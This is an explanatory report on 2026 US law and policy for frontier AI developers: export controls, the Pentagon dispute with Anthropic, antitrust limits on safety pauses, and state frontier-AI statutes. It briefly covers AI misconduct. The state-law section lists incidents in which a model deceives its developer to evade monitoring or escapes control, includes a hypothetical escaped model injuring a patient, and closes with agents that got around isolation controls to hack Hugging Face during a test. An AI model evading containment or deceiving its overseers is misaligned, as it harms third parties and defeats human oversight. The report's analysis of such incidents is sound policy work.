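| The SEC | The company misled investors about something material; for the most serious charges, that it did so knowingly or recklessly | Fines, repayment of profits and bans on executives |
| The Justice Department, if a federal agency was a customer | The company knowingly made a false claim that mattered to the agency's decision to pay | Up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |
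| The delivery firm | The company was careless, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage | Compensation for the damage |

The falsehood would be easy to prove by checking whether the company has an auditor's report. But that proof would do little for the delivery firm, which suffered the most direct harm, because the firm had never read the claim or relied on it. Its case would depend on what the company did to control the agent.

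Suppose another developer also hires no auditor, but never signed the Accord and never claims to have had an audit. The FTC has no false statement to challenge, and customers have no broken contract term to sue over. Investors would also struggle to sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. Silence can still violate the rule if it turns something else the company said into a half-truth.

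The delivery firm could still sue the silent developer for negligence on nearly the same terms. The FTC could also call the developer's conduct unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the conduct's benefits do not outweigh. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so they cannot always stay silent.

A signatory that hired no auditor and said nothing about it would fall between the two. It would not have lied about an audit, but it did publicly agree to engage an auditor by 31 December 2026. If it kept presenting itself as honouring the Accord, the FTC would have a much better case.

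### Does liability encourage vague promises?

A cautious lawyer who read the table above might advise a company to promise as little as possible. "We work with outside experts" is legally safer than "An independent auditor will test our monitoring system every quarter", although customers and officials would learn much more from the second sentence. If only clear promises can be enforced, companies could benefit from making vague ones.

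This is a serious objection to relying on liability for promises about the future. The Accord's wording is consistent with it. The text leaves "independent" undefined, and under the later schedule, companies would only "aim" to convene a board committee. Fear of lawsuits may explain this wording, but companies also prefer flexibility, and six competitors may have been unable to agree on anything more exact.

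The objection is much weaker for statements about the past. A company that has had an audit can say so and name the auditor, the date and the systems examined. Liability makes that statement more valuable, because a competitor without an audit cannot safely copy it. Customers can also encourage such statements by insisting on specific terms in their contracts.

Abolishing liability would not solve the problem either. Companies might then make more specific promises, but nobody would have much reason to believe them.

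### How the government can apply pressure without a broken promise

The laws above let someone hold a company to its own statements. The government also has powers that do not depend on a company's promises. It can choose its suppliers, require a licence for exports and exclude a company from sensitive systems. Officials need a legal basis to exercise each power, but they can use the prospect of it to influence decisions that the law leaves to the company.

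Purchasing is the most ordinary of the three. In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. A customer is normally entitled to choose the supplier whose terms it prefers, but one as large as the federal government can make a refusal costly, and other buyers may follow its lead.

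### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

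According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company reportedly prompted the letter by telling senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities without restriction. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

The government's letter required Anthropic to suspend access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Congressional Research Service says, less exactly, that the government required Anthropic to suspend access.

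The letter took a form known as an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This one relied on two legal provisions:

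- **Title 50, section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code:** part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Title 15, section 744.22(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations:** lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

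Both provisions exist to control exports, so whether they cover Fable 5 depends largely on whether someone who types a question into it and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt this. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and a user of Fable never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said so in opinions it issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

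The department could point to distillation, in which foreign developers send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies. Access may therefore let them copy some of what makes the model valuable. But that risk would not easily explain a worldwide restriction based on a regulation about particular countries.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The letter announcing the exemption also said that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, leaving the legal question open.

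Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore cause a public AI model to be withdrawn within days, while the official testing process was voluntary and not yet in place.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

During contract talks with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic asked to keep two restrictions on the military's use of Claude: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and refused.

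On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon based its supply-chain risk designations on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
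|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Court | A federal district court | The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| First result | Temporary block on 26 March 2026 | Designation upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |
| Final ruling of the district court | On 27 August the judge permanently barred enforcement of the designation and of Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Not applicable |
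| Main reason | The Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as administrative law | The Pentagon had enough evidence of a security risk and had followed a fair process |

Both rulings can be in effect at once because they concern different actions. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order for contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

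The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "supply chain risk". Section 4713 defines it as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. This seems to describe spies and saboteurs, whereas Anthropic had openly stated the limits it wanted.

The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) nonetheless found ample support for the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way overseas. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting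 AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The decision could affect other developers, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reasoning, a safeguard might count as a security risk if it could stop a model from doing what the military wanted. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

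On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

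### How free a company is to refuse

Anthropic refused the Pentagon and survived. The $200 million contract was small for a company that reported annualized revenue of more than $47 billion in May 2026. Publicity from the dispute seems to have helped it with consumers. The day after the designation, Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

Refusal still had consequences. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, and the company told the courts that the government was causing it irreparable harm. It has also warned prospective investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Other companies can see these consequences when officials ask them to do something voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

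Courts can protect a company that refuses, but they work slowly. Anthropic won its temporary order in California 17 days after it sued, and the final ruling took more than five months. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Even a company with a strong case may prefer to negotiate if its newest product is off the market and a competitor's is not.

The two disputes also show that government pressure does not always favour safety. Officials wanted tighter control of Fable 5, a model with dangerous abilities, but the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits that the company considered necessary for safety. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would probably have found it much harder to keep those limits.

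## Antitrust limits on safety cooperation between AI companies

Antitrust law can penalise companies for keeping promises they made to competitors. It rarely prevents joint research on AI safety, but it could prohibit the leading developers from agreeing to slow AI development.

### Why a safety agreement can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend these agreements by showing that they had good reasons or did no harm.

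Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefits.

Antitrust limits on cooperation apply only when companies have an agreement, though it does not have to be in writing. Google could legally delay a model because OpenAI's published safety research worried it, but the delay might be illegal if Google made it because OpenAI had promised to do the same.

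The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations, with penalties of up to $100 million in fines for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. The FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can also sue, so a sympathetic administration is not enough to protect a company. Private parties who win normally recover three times their losses.

Good intentions are also a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) doubts that courts would accept such a defence from AI companies, but sees some merit in the argument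 that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers.

Courts have reason to be wary of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust fumes to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case.

### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk

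The risk depends mainly on whether an agreement limits what a company can develop or sell.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share methods of testing models | Low | Better tests can improve everyone's products, and each company still decides what to release |
| Share reports of incidents | Low to moderate | The reports help others avoid the same failure, but can reveal unreleased products or launch plans |
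| Agree on a common threshold for release | Moderate to high | A recommended threshold resembles a technical standard; a promise not to release models above it limits output |
| Agree to delay or cap development | High | A court could treat the agreement as illegal per se |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. They may also have wanted to keep their newest work from a rival.

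The design of a pause can change the risk considerably. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

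- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little risk because the companies have not agreed to anything.
- The companies sign a contract to pause. A court might well find this illegal per se.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause. This is easier to defend if the auditor is independent and uses objective tests, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
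- A law requires the pause. Companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

A purely voluntary pause is the safest option legally but probably the least effective, since no company can be confident that the others will stop. Companies could solve this by promising to pause, checking on each other and penalising anyone who cheats. But as Felstead points out, those measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

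### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Felstead's November 2025 list of its members also includes Amazon and Meta, but not xAI or Nvidia, which both signed the Accord.

In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about the flaws and dangerous abilities of frontier models, and about threats to those models. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. The Forum also publishes technical reports on subjects such as safety testing and supports independent research through its AI Safety Fund.

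Unlike the NIST consortium, the Forum answers to a handful of large developers. A new president cannot change its mission, and its members can discuss problems that only frontier developers have, but smaller developers and the public have no say in its work.

The small membership also increases the Forum's antitrust risk, because nearly all the members compete directly with each other. Its staff can reduce the risk by keeping members from exchanging prices, launch dates and other commercial details. But the Forum has no general immunity, so members who agreed to delay a model would not lower their legal risk by doing so at a Forum meeting.

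### What existing laws protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures between competitors under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement also face only ordinary damages instead of triple damages. In some cases the losing side has to pay the winner's legal fees.

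The act suits joint projects such as designing tests for biological risks. However, Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. It also generally excludes promises not to do other research. The act would therefore not help companies that agreed to pause, although such an agreement would not automatically be illegal.

Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004. To qualify, a body must have open and balanced procedures, decide by consensus and allow appeals. But the protection covers only the body, so the companies that take part can still face triple damages.

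A court can also hold a company liable for manipulating a standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep a rival plastic product out of an electrical safety code. The Supreme Court refused to give them antitrust immunity. A large AI developer would run the same risk if it recruited allies to vote for a safety standard that only large developers could afford to meet.

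A company can describe a specific proposed plan to the Justice Department and receive a business review letter stating the department's current enforcement intentions. A favourable letter makes a government lawsuit unlikely, but the department can change its position, and the letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

Companies also had general guidance until December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies were working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but, like a review letter, they would not bind private plaintiffs.

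Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones, for actions they take under a voluntary agreement with the government. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies for the COVID-19 pandemic.

Under this procedure, the president or a delegated official must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep full records, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

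The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to hold back models that could attack power grids might qualify. A general limit on how intelligent models can become would be harder to justify.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also contains an antitrust exemption, which lets companies share information about cyber threats. It could cover a warning that hackers had found a way to steal a model's weights, but probably not a report that a model had deceived its developers in a test. The news site ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections were helping to delay a long-term renewal of the law.

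### Whether a government host gives immunity

Government hosting or a White House signing does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices argued that federal officials had known about the buying and supported it. The Supreme Court held that this would not have protected them even if true, because Congress had created a specific procedure for approving such programmes and the companies had not used it.

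By the same reasoning, President Trump's signature on the Accord does not exempt the signatories from antitrust law. NIST's role as host does not protect the members of its consortium either, since the CRADA statute contains no antitrust exemption.

The Accord's main commitments carry little antitrust risk because hiring an auditor or forming a board committee does not limit what a company can sell. The signatories' regular meetings could create more risk if the discussion moved from safety standards to launch dates. Having a Justice Department lawyer attend would make such discussions less likely and might help show that the companies had a legitimate purpose, but it would not stop a customer from suing.

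The government acted alone when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The request involved no agreement between competitors, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act did not prevent OpenAI from complying.

### The 2026 debate over a waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

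Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The following day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products.

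Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They also argue that the talk of a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

This last argument is fairly weak, because a careful company might ask for a waiver even if it thought its conduct was legal. Competitors also have a right to lobby together for a change in the law. The plaintiffs' harder task will be to show that the companies made each other a specific promise, since companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a product. The Accord, which leaders of all four companies signed 11 days later, contains no such promise.

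From the start, FTC chair Ferguson was suspicious of calls for an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thinks regulation would protect the leading companies from new competitors, and an exemption would then let those companies stop competing with each other. He stressed that this was his personal opinion.

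Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation between competitors, and as a commissioner he voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. Another senior American official was more open in September, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

The companies' request seems to have grown from the narrow waiver Amodei had asked for. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

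Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports similar views from a panel of experts asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most rejected an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

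These lawyers are probably right about shared tests and most incident reports. They are less convincing about a slowdown, because neither guidance nor a review letter would have stopped the four consumers from suing. Even a company that expected to win might avoid a useful project if it meant years in court.

A Senate bill would provide firmer protection. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026, before Amodei's essay. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office, the bill would create a defence for companies that work together in good faith solely to deal with a defined AI security risk, such as distillation by Chinese developers.

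PRIA's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* explains that the bill would also cover limited delays and restrictions. Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice, and a court could stop any conduct that harmed competition or made the security risk worse. Because the protection is a defence, a company could still face a lawsuit and would have to prove that it qualified.

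Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the bill because they think legal uncertainty deters legitimate work. In a statement released by Senator Banks's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that under the bill, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

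On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their models can become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in intelligence.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely words.

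OpenAI can probably make the proposal without breaking the law. The FTC sometimes treats an invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, even if nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, which printed newspaper advertising inserts, with using an earnings call to invite its only real rival to stop competing on price. But a public argument for safety limits is much easier to defend than an offer to end a price war.

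Carrying out the proposal could be much riskier, depending on how the companies did it.

| How the limit would work | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| OpenAI sets a limit for itself | Legal, because there is no agreement |
| Companies develop a shared test of perplexity | Probably legal, but exchanging scores for unreleased models would reveal each company's progress |
| A standards body recommends a limit, and each company decides whether to follow it | Lower risk, if the companies do not promise each other to follow it |
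| Companies promise each other to stay within a limit | High risk, possibly illegal per se |
| Companies make the same promise under section 708 | Protected, if the government approves the agreement and everyone follows the procedure |
| Congress imposes the limit | Legal, because the companies are obeying a statute |

If the companies each promised not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 on a shared test until it had adequate safeguards, they would in effect be agreeing not to improve their products beyond a certain point. They could ask a court to apply the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, as courts sometimes do for unfamiliar arrangements. They could also argue that the limit was temporary and that customers want safe models.

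A plaintiff could reply that the companies could have agreed on safeguards without a cap. The rule on safeguards would also require someone to judge whether they are adequate. If the companies did this together, they could hold back a rival that was about to overtake them. An independent assessor would make this abuse less likely, but the companies would still have agreed to limit their products.

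OpenAI's proposal therefore needs the government's help to make the limits binding. The administration could use section 708 without waiting for Congress, but the attorney general would have to consult Ferguson, and officials have already accused the industry of trying to keep out competitors.

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, but in June he did not expect one soon. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them with each other.

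## State laws that bind frontier developers

Three states have passed laws that set safety duties specifically for frontier developers, but Congress has not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

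All three laws require large developers to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. None requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model.

### Which developers the laws cover

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

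The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could build a very capable model below the threshold, and neither act would treat it as a frontier model. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The National Law Review expects the law's scope to change as a result, though the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

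Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as reporting incidents. But the main penalties in both acts are fines that apply only to large developers, so a start-up that ignored these duties would not face those fines.

### How a company's own policy becomes binding

Both acts require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

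The acts penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it. The state does not write or approve the framework. The acts also ban false statements about catastrophic risk in general, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A rival that promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate could legally release an identical model without an outside test.

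The acts therefore tempt companies to write vague promises, just as the laws on deception do. They limit this a little, because a company must address all ten subjects and anyone can compare its framework with its competitors'. New York is slightly stricter, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" them.

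This mechanism can also give legal force to a voluntary pledge. If a company that signed the White House Accord wrote its promise of an outside audit into its framework, California's attorney general could seek a fine the first time the company skipped the audit. The FTC normally cannot seek a fine for a first deception.

Both acts define "catastrophic" risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A developer that expected its model to cause no more than $900 million in damage could leave that risk out of its framework.

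### Reports before release

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card, which the leading developers already published voluntarily. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

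Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. This requirement may still be among the most useful parts of the laws, because it covers models that a company has not released and may never release.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

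- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

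The first item is narrow. It would not cover foreign spies stealing the weights of the world's most capable model if nobody was hurt.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that it happened |
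| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Who can sue for penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add duties by regulation | Very limited | The office can add reporting and publication requirements |

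California takes incident reports from developers and the public through the online portal of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES must send the legislature an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a serious danger to the public or a violation of the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

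The act's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves in place. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own, but the state's general law still applies.

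### What Illinois adds

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance.

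The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York.

The Accord's signatories should have had auditors for a year by then. But a company can leave the Accord at any time, whereas avoiding Illinois law would mean giving up business in the state. Both kinds of audit may be weakened by the fact that the company largely writes the standard the auditor applies.

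### What the laws leave to the company

No state official can block the release of a frontier model the way a drug regulator can block the sale of a drug. The California and New York acts do not require any particular test, limit how dangerous a model may be, or impose a waiting period before release. A developer could publish a report saying that its model can help design a pathogen, release the model the same day, and still comply with the reporting rules, as long as its framework allowed the release.

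New York's act bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the act does not require the office to judge the model, and the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 a day.

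Legislators in both states had first passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other.

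### One incident under both laws

Suppose a large developer discovers at 10 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its frontier models has escaped from an internal test. The model has disabled a New York clinic's computers, and a patient has been injured as a result. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the developer must report it in both states.

- **2 March, 10 a.m.:** If the model still threatens other patients, the developer must have told a suitable authority, such as the police.
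- **4 March, 10 a.m.:** The developer must have reported the incident to New York's office.
- **16 March:** The developer must have reported it to California's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's 72-hour period could start earlier. If staff had seen logs on 26 February that gave them good reason to believe the model had hurt someone, the period would end on the morning of 1 March.

Now suppose the developer skipped a monitoring step that its framework required, reports nothing to either state, and later tells the public that it followed the framework. Those are three violations in each state. California could seek up to $3 million. If a court counted violations from the same incident as "subsequent" ones, New York could seek $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million, bringing the total for both states to $10 million.

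In May 2026, Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of more than $47 billion a year, or $10 million in less than two hours. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, $10 million is about a week's revenue. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover on makers of general-purpose models, which would be about $1.4 billion for Anthropic.

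The fines alone are unlikely to deter a leading developer that stands to gain billions from an early release. The laws may work better by forcing developers to disclose information. A company that admitted to breaking its framework would have trouble with customers and investors, and an injured patient's lawyer could use the admission in a negligence case.

### The Hugging Face hack as a first test

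SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, though the law apparently did not require the company to report it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

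The reason lies in the four definitions. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the definition that covers deception. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, but they did so during a test of their hacking abilities, and the law exempts behaviour that an evaluation is designed to elicit. One could argue that the exemption does not apply because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking only inside the test environment. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger reporting under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

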